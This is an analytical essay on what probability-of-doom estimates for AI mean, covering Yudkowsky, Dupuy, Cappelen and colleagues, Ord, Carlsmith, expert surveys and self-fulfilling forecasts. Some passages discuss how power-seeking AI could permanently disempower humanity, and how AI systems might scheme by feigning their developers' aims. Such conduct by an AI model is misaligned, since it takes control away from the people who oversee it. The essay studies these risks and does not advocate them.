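Yudkowsky published the essay, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give AI the goals people intend it to have. He also thought it would hardly help if the leading companies stopped. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

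He didn't conclude that people should stop trying. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains the essay as a remedy for a common weakness. People who see no decent chance of success often do nothing at all, instead of whatever gives them the best chance. Yudkowsky therefore suggested a goal they could actually achieve, which was to help humanity die with a little more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are

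$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each doubling of the odds adds one to this number, however small the odds were. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 10,000, or about 0.01%. A project that doubles them raises the probability to only 0.02%. After ten such projects the odds are 1,024 to 10,000, and the probability is still only 9%. After thirteen it is 45%, and after fourteen it is 62%. Someone who counted percentage points would value the fourteenth project far more than the first, although each doubled the odds.

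Yudkowsky expected only a handful of doublings in the odds of survival, after which everyone would die anyway. Doubling the odds also helps much less when survival is unlikely. It adds 17 percentage points to a 50% chance, but less than one to a 1% chance. Yudkowsky's own behavior fits this, since he says he worked hardest, partly burning himself out, when survival seemed about 50% likely, and that he was now trying a little less hard. A very low chance of survival can be a good reason not to sacrifice one's health, but it isn't a reason to do nothing.

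His way of measuring dignity is also good evidence that he didn't literally mean that survival was "unattainable". If the chance of survival were exactly zero, doubling it would achieve nothing and nobody could earn any dignity. When he jokes that doubling our chances would take them "from 0% to 0%", he is rounding. He grants that with enough dignity people might not die at all, though he tells readers not to count on it.

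Much of the essay warns against other ways of reacting to despair. One is to assume that a long shot will work because "we're all dead anyway" if it doesn't. Yudkowsky objects that people who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Somebody who makes three, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with less than a 1% chance of being real. He also rejects the idea that people facing extinction have nothing to lose and may as well lie or do something terrible to prevent it. He expects desperate schemes to fail and usually to do harm, and he thinks people will need to trust each other to take a real chance if one ever appears.

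*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls this way of thinking depressing and questions whether it is the best way to improve the odds, even if Yudkowsky is right about everything else. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still win the game. A player who can win only if the last card is a heart should play as if a heart is coming, because otherwise nothing he does matters. This advice is sound and compatible with Yudkowsky's warning, as long as the player remembers that a heart probably isn't coming and doesn't bet his house on one.

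Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky was serious. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the essay "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke". At the end of the essay, an imaginary reader asks whether it was all a joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", but then tells the reader to decide what to believe by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI explained that only the title and this last answer were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed this explanation, which should settle the matter. But readers had some reason to think he was joking, because he had deliberately made the essay easy to dismiss as a joke.

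The colleague also denied that MIRI had given up or that everyone there was equally pessimistic. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had put the danger at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Since then Yudkowsky has changed his advice more than his forecast. In 2022 he wrote that the problem wasn't mainly a political one of getting people to listen. By 2023 he was calling on governments to shut down the development of dangerous AI. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) explains that MIRI now puts policy and communication ahead of technical alignment research and wants to persuade the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide. A worldwide ban would answer Yudkowsky's earlier objection that another company would take over, because it would bind that company too.

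### Treating the catastrophe as already fixed

Yudkowsky worries that people who believe in doom will despair. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the philosopher who builds on Jonas, has almost the opposite worry, that people who know about a catastrophe don't believe in it firmly enough to act. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he writes about catastrophes that could wipe out the human race, and holds that people are the sole cause of what will happen to them.

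Dupuy blames inaction on how we think about time. We usually picture the future as a tree with catastrophe on only some of its branches, so catastrophe seems merely possible and we always seem to have time to avoid it. He proposes that we think instead in "projected time", in which the future is fixed and we look back from it to ask what we could have done to prevent the catastrophe. Our actions still cause the future, but the future we foresee also affects our actions. He calls this approach "enlightened doomsaying". *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of Dupuy's *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022), reports that he wants us to regard catastrophes as "ineluctable" and to predict them "so that they will not come true".

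The catastrophe comes through what people do, as the birth of Oedipus came through Laius, so this isn't the idle argument. An obvious objection is that if people believe the prediction and prevent the catastrophe, then the prediction was false and the catastrophe was never fixed in the future. Dupuy thinks Jonah ran away from his mission because he foresaw that his own prophecy would prove false in this way.

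A toy example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 90% if nobody expects it, and falls steadily as people take it more seriously, down to 5% if everyone is certain of it. If people assign it a probability x, the actual risk is 0.90 − 0.85x. Their forecast is correct only if

$$x = 0.90 - 0.85x$$

which gives x ≈ 0.49. If people expect a 49% risk, the risk will be 49%. If they are certain of the catastrophe, it almost certainly won't happen. Here certainty would save the most lives, but it would also be a false belief, and anyone who worked out how the example works would stop being certain.

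Part of Dupuy's answer is that an averted catastrophe remains real in a sense. Simmons (2016), in *Reasoning the Disaster*, quotes him as writing that "it will forever remain true that it could have taken place". Dupuy also holds that the future becomes necessary only once it has happened, but from then on it has always been necessary. He thinks nuclear deterrence works because a war that nobody wants could still start by accident, so the catastrophe always keeps a small place in the future and people stay afraid of it.

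These answers make his view more consistent but take away much of its force. Anyone who believes in a branching future can agree that an averted catastrophe could have happened. If the catastrophe has only a small place in the future, people who understand the theory will expect to avoid it and will lack the certainty that was supposed to make them act.

Enlightened doomsaying is more convincing as an exercise of the imagination. Before starting a project, some teams imagine that it has already failed and ask why. This helps them notice dangers without anyone having to believe that the project will fail. Believing it would probably make the exercise backfire, at least if people who see no decent chance of success tend to do nothing.

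### The doomed climber

The conclusion of the idle argument is that precautions are useless, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that they may be worse than useless. In their example, you are watching a rock climber who you are completely sure will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so that she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

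They think AI safety work may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

- *Certain failure*: AI will sooner or later fail disastrously, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
- *Getting worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- *Comparison*: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we do safety work than if we don't.
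- *Common decency*: we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't try to make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general, since locking your front door, for example, doesn't help burglars become more dangerous.

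The argument does not depend on failure being certain. Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of harm and a late one 10, and that safety work has an 80% chance of preventing failure and otherwise only postpones it. The expected harm with safety work is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, compared with 1 unit without it. Safety work would have to prevent failure more than 90% of the time to be worthwhile. If the early failure killed 10,000 people and the late one killed everybody, it would have to prevent failure more than 99.999% of the time.

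Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures can only be so reliable, because they all depend on fallible people and devices. Safety also takes precision, like hitting the center of a dartboard, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage at random. Even if AI helped to improve safety as fast as it became more dangerous, the balance would fluctuate, and the danger would only have to get ahead once to cause a disaster. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but if Luthor ever overtakes him, disaster will follow, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

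How convincing this argument is depends on whether the yearly risk can keep falling. If the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, there is about an 81% chance that AI will never fail disastrously. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, AI will almost certainly fail disastrously at some point. Cappelen and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect a minimum but no evidence of how high it is. If it were 0.1% a year, the average wait for a disaster would be about a thousand years, and it would be absurd to refuse to do safety work because of what will probably happen by then.

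People can also reject the second premise by proposing to reduce the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures, such as developing antiviral drugs before an AI spreads a virus. But they think damage is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and that such measures could make matters worse by changing when failures happen. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years before AI fails, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. If the failure is instead equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the expected harm is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. They think measures that both prevent failures and soften them might well be worth having. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell.

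The most important reply is that the argument puts too much weight on the *first* failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but obviously you should still save it. Similarly, someone who is certain that AI will eventually kill everyone still has a reason to prevent smaller disasters before then.

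The three philosophers answer that nobody can be sure AI will kill everyone, because a superintelligence might ignore people much as people ignore ants. An early disaster might then frighten people into preventing a larger one. Even if extinction were certain, it might come sooner if AI seemed safe and so attracted more money. Both answers are possible, but neither shows that safety work does more harm than good, and the philosophers admit that this case is complicated.

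The example of the climber also leaves out the best thing to do, which is to persuade her to come down. She is certain to fall only if she keeps climbing. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possible reply that people might choose not to build extremely powerful AI, and suggest that their argument might support banning some AI research or restricting hardware. So even if they are right that safety work does harm while AI keeps getting more powerful, this is a reason to stop making it more powerful rather than to do nothing.

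### How certain is certain enough?

A student who is certain he'll fail an exam only because he knows he won't study can't sensibly use that certainty as a reason not to study. He might easily pass if he studied. A government makes the same mistake if it refuses to restrain AI because doom is certain, when it is certain of doom only because it is certain that no government will restrain AI.

It is different for someone who thinks that people might restrain AI and is still certain of doom. Let A be any action that has some chance of happening, such as a treaty. The probability that the treaty happens and people survive can't be greater than the probability that people survive, so

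$$P(\text{survival}|A) \le \frac{P(\text{survival})}{P(A)}$$

Someone who is completely certain of doom, but thinks the treaty is possible, must believe that humanity would go extinct even with the treaty. She has no reason to support it as a way to prevent extinction, though she might still support it to save lives in the meantime.

If the probability of survival is even slightly above zero, the conclusion can be different. Suppose it is 1%. If a treaty has a 50% chance of happening, it can't raise the probability of survival above 2%. But if the treaty has only a 1% chance, it might guarantee survival. A very high probability of doom therefore limits how much likely actions can help, but hardly limits how much unlikely ones can. Even if Yudkowsky's 99.5% is his overall forecast, he can consistently believe that a treaty would save everyone, as long as he thinks the chance of people agreeing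 to it is at most 1 in 200.

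## What a probability of doom assumes about human action

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about dangers to humanity's whole future, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that AI has about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His estimate already allowed for people responding to these dangers, which he thought they would probably take more seriously as the dangers grew. If he had assumed "business as usual", with concern and spending staying at their current levels, his estimates would have been substantially higher. He thought those higher figures would mislead readers about the chance that a catastrophe actually happens.

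In the book, Ord started from what he took to be the experts' view, a roughly one in two chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century. If only AI of that kind can cause the catastrophe, his overall risk of one in ten implies a risk of one in five if such AI is built. So his opinion could be reported as 10% (the overall risk after the expected response), 20% (the risk if such AI is built, still counting the expected safety work), or some higher number he didn't state (the risk if nobody makes a special effort).

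It is therefore a mistake to cite Ord's 10% as a reason not to act. Suppose someone puts the risk at 35% under business as usual and 5% with a serious effort, and thinks there is a five in six chance of a serious effort. Their overall risk is 10%. That figure doesn't show that no effort is needed, because it is low only on the assumption that a serious effort is likely.

### Carlsmith's six steps

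Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, explained his reasoning in much more detail. In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power their designers never meant them to have. The systems he worried about can make and carry out plans, understand their situation well enough to see how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at important work such as science, hacking or political strategy. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

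| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
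| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Someone who is sure that such AI is feasible, and that companies and governments will badly want it, can set the first two steps to 100%. The remaining four probabilities multiply to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%.

This 10% differs slightly from the risk *if AI is built*, because people can have strong incentives to build something and still refrain. In Carlsmith's scheme, the chance of a successful ban lowers the probability of the fourth step, since people can't lose control of a system that nobody has deployed. Suppose his 65% for that step included a 20% chance of such a ban. If people did deploy the systems, the step's probability would then be about 81%, and the overall risk would be about 12%.

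The 10% also takes into account what people are likely to do to reduce the risk. How hard it is to build safe systems depends partly on how much research people do, and whether dangerous ones get deployed depends on how careful companies are. The fifth step depends most obviously on human action. Carlsmith thought people would often respond to early failures by fixing or withdrawing the systems, which is one reason he gave the step only 40%. If nobody corrected anything and the step were certain, his other estimates would give an overall risk of 13% instead of 5%, or 25% instead of 10% with the first two steps granted.

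Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. A reader who sees "Carlsmith, 10%" has to check whether it is a rough version of that estimate or his earlier estimate with two of its steps assumed to be true.

### Numbers in the news

Few public estimates come with this much explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. In the newspaper's account, he didn't say what he assumed people would do in those ten years.

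The article's summary changes the estimate twice. It gives the period as "this decade", probably because another researcher, Jacob Coxon, had talked about "the end of the decade" when he resigned from Anthropic the same week. The decade has less than five years left. The summary also gives a 10% chance that AI *could* wipe out humanity. The chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone must be at least as high as the chance that it does so, and may be much higher. For example, governments with nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people today, but very probably won't.

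*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Williams's overall forecast may be lower than Irving's, although Williams sounds much gloomier. If he saw a 60% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and thought that either would reduce the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%. If he thinks regulation would barely help, his overall figure is close to 70%. His condition suggests that he thinks regulation would make a difference, but we would need his estimate of the risk *with* regulation to know how large a difference.

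### What surveys ask

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question about catastrophe was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. About 10% of invited researchers replied, and the organizers think people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented.

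AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording, which has hardly changed from year to year. Each researcher got one of three versions of the question at random. The general version asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asks about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and a third adds a 100-year limit.

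None of these questions mentions what people will do about the danger. A researcher who took them literally would give an overall forecast, allowing for every treaty, safety technique and lucky escape they expect. But some researchers may have pictured AI advancing with nobody intervening, perhaps partly because the phrase "future AI advances" seems to imply that the advances will happen. The results don't show how many people read the question each way.

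These estimates also can't show whether researchers think the danger is preventable. The median would still be 10% whether they all believed that an international treaty would remove the risk completely or that it would be useless.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, also notes that because the questions combine extinction with disempowerment, the answers don't show how much of the risk is literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low. In an experiment she discusses, a different group of forecasters gave probabilities of extinction nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. She doubts that this explains away her results, since a researcher with a tiny number in mind would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Still, the experiment suggests that small changes to a question can matter.

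*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a talk at Harvard. The organizers adapted the general AI Impacts question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, a change that bears directly on human action. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the average was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023.

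The tenfold difference in risk may not be due to the new word alone. People who go to a talk about AI risk are probably already more worried than most. They also chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and they answered more than two years later, when AI was much more capable. The survey's organizers list all of these differences along with the new word, and the results don't show how much each contributed. AI Impacts already assigns its questions at random, so it could easily test the effect of the wording by adding a version that says "if people make no special effort to prevent it".

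The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does state a condition, but it is about technology. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The experts answered once assuming that AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and once assuming that it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The median for 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid.

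The difference between 10% and 2% is weak evidence of how much a deliberate slowdown would help. Progress could be slow because the science turns out to be hard or because governments restrain the companies, and an expert who imagines slow progress has to weigh both possibilities. If governments agreed on restraint, the risk might be well below 2%, since governments capable of that would probably take other precautions too. It might also be above 2%, if restraint drove the most dangerous projects into secret laboratories.

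Both figures also include whatever response the experts expect in each world. Some of them wrote that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So the institute learned how likely experts think one kind of response is, but not how much they think it would reduce the risk.

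The institute's definition of catastrophe also differs from doom. It covers a disaster that killed 15% of humanity even if everyone else recovered, but not a permanent loss of control in which few people died, which the AI Impacts wording would include. The definitions alone therefore don't show which of the two 10% figures describes the more alarming view.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the same risks with and without action to reduce them. It had 272 experts rate 24 risks in three rounds. Under business as usual, they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. With "pragmatic mitigations", they judged only five that likely: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

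This is much closer to a measurement of preventability, and the experts evidently think ordinary precautions would help. But counting the risks above 10% gives only a crude idea of how much. A risk that fell from 11% to 9% would drop off the list, while one that fell from 60% to 12% would stay on it. A pragmatic response may also fall far short of the best one available, so the study can't show that the five remaining risks are hard to reduce further. Finally, a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and humanity has survived many events of that size.

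### Is the number fatalistic?

Isaac King finds p(doom) too ambiguous. He advises people to specify the exact event when talking to someone who understands probability, and to say something plain to anyone else, such as that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. A reader of his post added that the number also leaves out what people do, making doom sound like a constant of physics when effective worldwide regulation might greatly reduce the risk.

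In 2026 an essayist on LessWrong called p(doom) a dumb meme and made fatalism a central part of the case against it. The essayist thinks that giving a probability of doom with no conditions attached treats everyone as a spectator. People can be right about the future by working out what will happen or by deciding it. A stranger watching you could sensibly estimate how likely you are to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, but you would do better to ask whether you want to say it.

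The essay's best example is people who give a low p(doom) because they think racing ahead would be so obviously dangerous that humanity is bound to slow down. Listeners who hear only the low number will conclude that AI is fairly safe and that caution is unnecessary. Ruth's 28.5% has the same problem, because she counted on people not building superintelligence.

Several readers replied that they have very little power over the outcome. One said that making the best possible choices for the rest of their life, rather than the worst, would probably change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. That person's forecast would be nearly the same whether it assumed good choices or bad ones. Another pointed out that forecasts can take one's own behavior into account. For example, someone typing alone in a room can be nearly certain that she won't say "Zimbabwe", because she knows she has no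 reason to speak.

These replies show that an overall p(doom) is a meaningful forecast, but not that people in general are powerless, because individually tiny effects can add up. If 5,000 people could each lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and their effects were additive, together they could lower it by 50 points. Each could truthfully say that their own choices barely matter, but not that the group's choices barely matter. The president of a nuclear power or the head of a leading AI company can't assume that even their own decisions are too small to count.

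Some readers went further and argued that each person should think of herself as deciding for everyone who reasons as she does. If thousands of people face the same choice and reason about it similarly, she can infer from her own decision to act that many of them will probably act too, much as a voter might treat her decision to vote as a sign of what similar people are doing. A skeptic answered that even slight differences between two minds make this link between their decisions negligible. Another reader thought that people's shared origins and culture keep the link fairly strong.

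That dispute is about what one person should count as the effect of her own choice. It doesn't affect whether people could prevent doom by acting together. Trade union members can win a strike together even if none of them believes her own vote influences anyone else's.

People also defend asking for the number on practical grounds. The host of *Doom Debates*, a show on which guests argue about AI risk, says that more than a third of his guests don't give an answer between 10% and 90%. In his experience, a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. He concedes that the question may show little more than whether someone thinks doom is a real possibility, but he finds that this explains a lot of disagreement about policy. Others add that experts who say only that the risk is "high"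 can sound calm when they think everyone will probably die. These are good reasons to ask for the number, but they don't show that the number is enough on its own.

### Asking for a policy instead

Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom), although many people assume he invented it. He suggests learning how someone thinks the world works by asking them for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

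This question reveals differences that a percentage doesn't. Ruth and Sam both put the risk at 28.5%, but Ruth would probably answer with a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, and Sam with safety rules for the companies that build it. The answer "none" is still ambiguous, because a fatalist might give it believing that no policy would be enough, while someone who thinks AI is harmless might give it believing that no policy is needed.

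The question is also about a policy that is both necessary and sufficient, which may not exist. If a treaty would prevent extinction, and strict control of computer chips would too, then each is sufficient and neither is necessary. One critic therefore proposed dropping "necessary" and asking only for a minimal sufficient policy. Another asked *whose* policy was meant, since it could be an international treaty, a rule that American regulators could make, or a change of heart among the twenty most powerful people in the AI companies. Someone who thinks a treaty would work but regulators could achieve nothing will seem hopeful or hopeless depending on which is meant.

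Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objects that the question makes prevention sound all-or-nothing, when some chance of extinction remains under any policy. It isn't clear whether a policy must reduce the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero to count as "preventing" extinction. He thinks people in AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them. One participant found this unhelpfully pedantic, arguing that "replace the broken hinge" is a good answer to someone who asks how to fix a door, even without the probability that it will work. Another replied that fixing doors is much easier than predicting the future. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years, but people could have discussed which policies would make peace more likely.

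Shlegeris thinks it is reasonable to ask for an overall probability that AI takes over. But when deciding what to work on, he mostly wants to know the probability of a bad outcome given certain facts about the AI and a certain strategy for dealing with it. One such fact is whether AI systems scheme, meaning they pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. One such strategy is for a responsible company with a three-year lead to use that time to be careful.

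Some invented numbers show what such a grid of probabilities can reveal:

| | Companies rush | A careful company uses a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems scheme | 60% | 15% |
| AI systems don't scheme | 5% | 1% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance of scheming, whichever strategy people follow. The risk is then 32.5% if companies rush and 8% if a careful company uses its lead. If there is a 30% chance of the careful strategy and companies otherwise rush, the overall risk is about 25%.

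Now suppose researchers discover that AI systems do scheme. The overall risk almost doubles, to 46.5%, and the benefit of being careful grows from 24.5 percentage points to 45. The discovery makes doom more likely, but it also makes people's choices matter more. Someone who followed only the overall risk could see a reason to despair without seeing how much more caution would now help.

Shlegeris's approach takes more work than Yudkowsky's question, and most people couldn't fill in such a grid with any confidence. Perhaps Yudkowsky's question works best as a way to open a conversation, because people have to say what kind of response they have in mind. The questioner can then ask how far that response would reduce the risk.

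### Predicting your own decision

The "Zimbabwe" example is a version of an older philosophical dispute. Wolfgang Spohn in the 1970s, and later Isaac Levi, argued that people can't assign probabilities to the actions they are choosing between. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. If this is right, anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence can't assign a probability to building it, so they can't use the usual formula to calculate an overall p(doom).

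One argument for the thesis is about betting odds, which people often use to measure someone's confidence. Suppose you are about to order coffee, which is worth $1 more to you than tea, and somebody offers you a ticket that pays $10 if you order tea. You should be willing to pay up to $9 for it, then order tea and collect the money. Normally, paying up to $9 for this ticket would show that you were 90% sure of winning. But you weren't 90% sure you would order tea, since you were about to order coffee. If the ticket paid $100, you would pay up to $99 and would seem to be 99% sure. Your apparent confidence changes with the payout because you control whether the ticket wins. Spohn and Levi concluded that a probability for your own choice makes no sense.

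The other argument is that such a probability would be useless. To choose between actions, you compare what would probably happen if you took each one. In symbols, the expected value of an action A is

$$EV(A) = \sum_i P(O_i|A)\,V(O_i)$$

where the O's are the possible outcomes and V is how good each one is. The probability that you will do A appears nowhere in the formula.

Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in 2002 and concluded that people can predict what they will do while they are still deciding. The philosopher James Joyce also disagreed with Levi, as did Alan Hájek in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016). A good answer to the betting argument is that it shows only that bets are a poor way to measure this belief. Similarly, a hot thermometer dipped into a drop of water will warm it and give the wrong reading, but the drop still had a temperature beforehand. Joyce adds that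 people who are deciding have unusual evidence about what they will do, because their confidence that they will do something can help bring it about.

These probabilities can also be useful. A woman who hasn't quite decided whether to take a job abroad may sensibly put off renewing her lease because she will probably go. She is using a prediction about one decision to help make another. She would be mistaken only to use the prediction to make the decision it is about, by taking the job because she will probably take it.

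The critics of the thesis seem to have the better case, but a narrower form of Spohn and Levi's point about usefulness still holds. A government deciding whether to restrain AI needs to know the risk if it acts and the risk if it doesn't. An overall p(doom) averages the two, weighted by a forecast of the decision the government is trying to make.

The restriction applies only to a choice that someone is making now. Even on the strict view, a citizen can put a probability on what her government will do, and a government can put one on what its rivals will do. A government can also predict what its own successors will do, and sometimes it should. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) imagined a Professor Procrastinate who is asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job, but if he accepts, he will never write the review. Many philosophers think he should decline. Similarly,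 a government might reject a treaty that would work only if later governments enforced it, because it expects that they won't. It would be treating their failure as a fact to plan around, which is reasonable if it can't bind them. But it could also try to write a treaty that is harder to abandon.

Most people who state a p(doom) are mainly predicting what other people will do, so neither side in this dispute gives them a reason to stop stating one. The dispute matters most for the few people who can decide what happens. If the head of an AI company says there is a 25% chance of doom, and part of that 25% is the chance that his own company will be reckless, he is partly predicting something he can decide himself.

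### Which questions to ask

Someone who hears "my p(doom) is 30%" can find out which claim the speaker is making with a few further questions:

- *What would have to happen, and by when?* The answer shows whether "doom" means extinction, a permanent loss of control or a disaster that most people would survive.
- *Does the number assume that someone builds superintelligence? If so, how likely is that?* With both numbers, a listener can tell a conditional warning from an overall forecast.
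- *What response are you counting on?* Ord's 10% already included one, while Williams's 70% assumed there would be no regulation or coordinated slowdown.
- *What would the risk be if people carried on as they are, and what would it be if they did the best they could?* The difference between these answers is how preventable the speaker thinks doom is.
- *Who would have to act, and how likely are they to do it?* A speaker may think that governments could prevent doom and that she personally can do almost nothing.

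People often hear "the best they could" as "the best we can realistically expect", so a speaker may still answer that nothing will work. If she says "they'd never agree to a ban", she is predicting what governments will choose. An interviewer can find out whether she thinks doom is inevitable by asking again for her probability of doom, this time assuming that governments did agree.

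## What warnings do to listeners and to the outcome

Amodei's claim that the belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling is about cause and effect. Someone can be right about the danger of AI, and careful to say "if", and still make things worse by discouraging her listeners. For this to happen, listeners have to conclude that nobody can prevent doom and do less as a result, and what they stop doing has to be something that would have helped. We can't tell whether this will happen from what the warning logically implies, because listeners can draw conclusions that the speaker's words don't support, and they can also believe the situation is hopeless and keep working on it.

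### Forecasts that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton described this kind of effect in "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948). A self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief and leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In his example, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton also noted the opposite case, usually called a self-defeating prophecy, in which a prediction leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true, as Jonah's prophecy about Nineveh did.

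The belief that doom will happen could fulfil itself in this way if everyone who might have prevented it gave up. But that wouldn't make the doom inevitable, because people could have prevented it, just as they could have prevented the failure of Merton's bank. Giving up might still waste the only years in which people could act, and doom would then become unpreventable, as rabies does. Amodei's charge therefore makes most sense as a claim that resignation raises the risk.

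Suppose that a trusted forecaster announces a probability of doom, p, and that the true risk depends on how people react. If alarm prompts them to act, the risk might be

$$\text{risk} = 0.6 - 0.5p$$

If alarm makes them give up, it might be

$$\text{risk} = 0.2 + 0.5p$$

| Announced probability | Risk if alarm prompts action | Risk if alarm breeds resignation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
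| 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 100% | 10% | 70% |

In both cases, a forecast of 40% is accurate and a forecast of 80% is wrong. But announcing 80% lowers the risk from 40% to 20% in the first case and raises it to 60% in the second. People who complain about talk of doom fear the second result, where exaggerating the danger makes it worse, though not by enough to make the forecast correct.

People have a motive to exaggerate the dangers of AI if they think alarm prompts action, and to reassure others if they think it leads to resignation.

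Real audiences contain both kinds of people. Let s be the share of influence held by those whom alarm prompts to act, and let everyone else give up. Averaging the two equations gives

$$\text{risk} = 0.2 + 0.4s + (0.5 - s)\,p$$

A more alarming forecast lowers the risk if s is more than one half and raises the risk if s is less than one half. If s is exactly one half, the risk is 40% whatever the forecaster announces. Listeners' influence matters here, not their number, so a warning that made a million people despair could still reduce the risk if it persuaded one president to act.

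A public forecast can be accurate even if it changes what happens. Herbert Simon showed this in 1954 for elections, where a published forecast may draw voters toward the leading candidate or toward the one who is behind. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same for prices that year. As long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, at least one possible forecast will still be right after people react to it.

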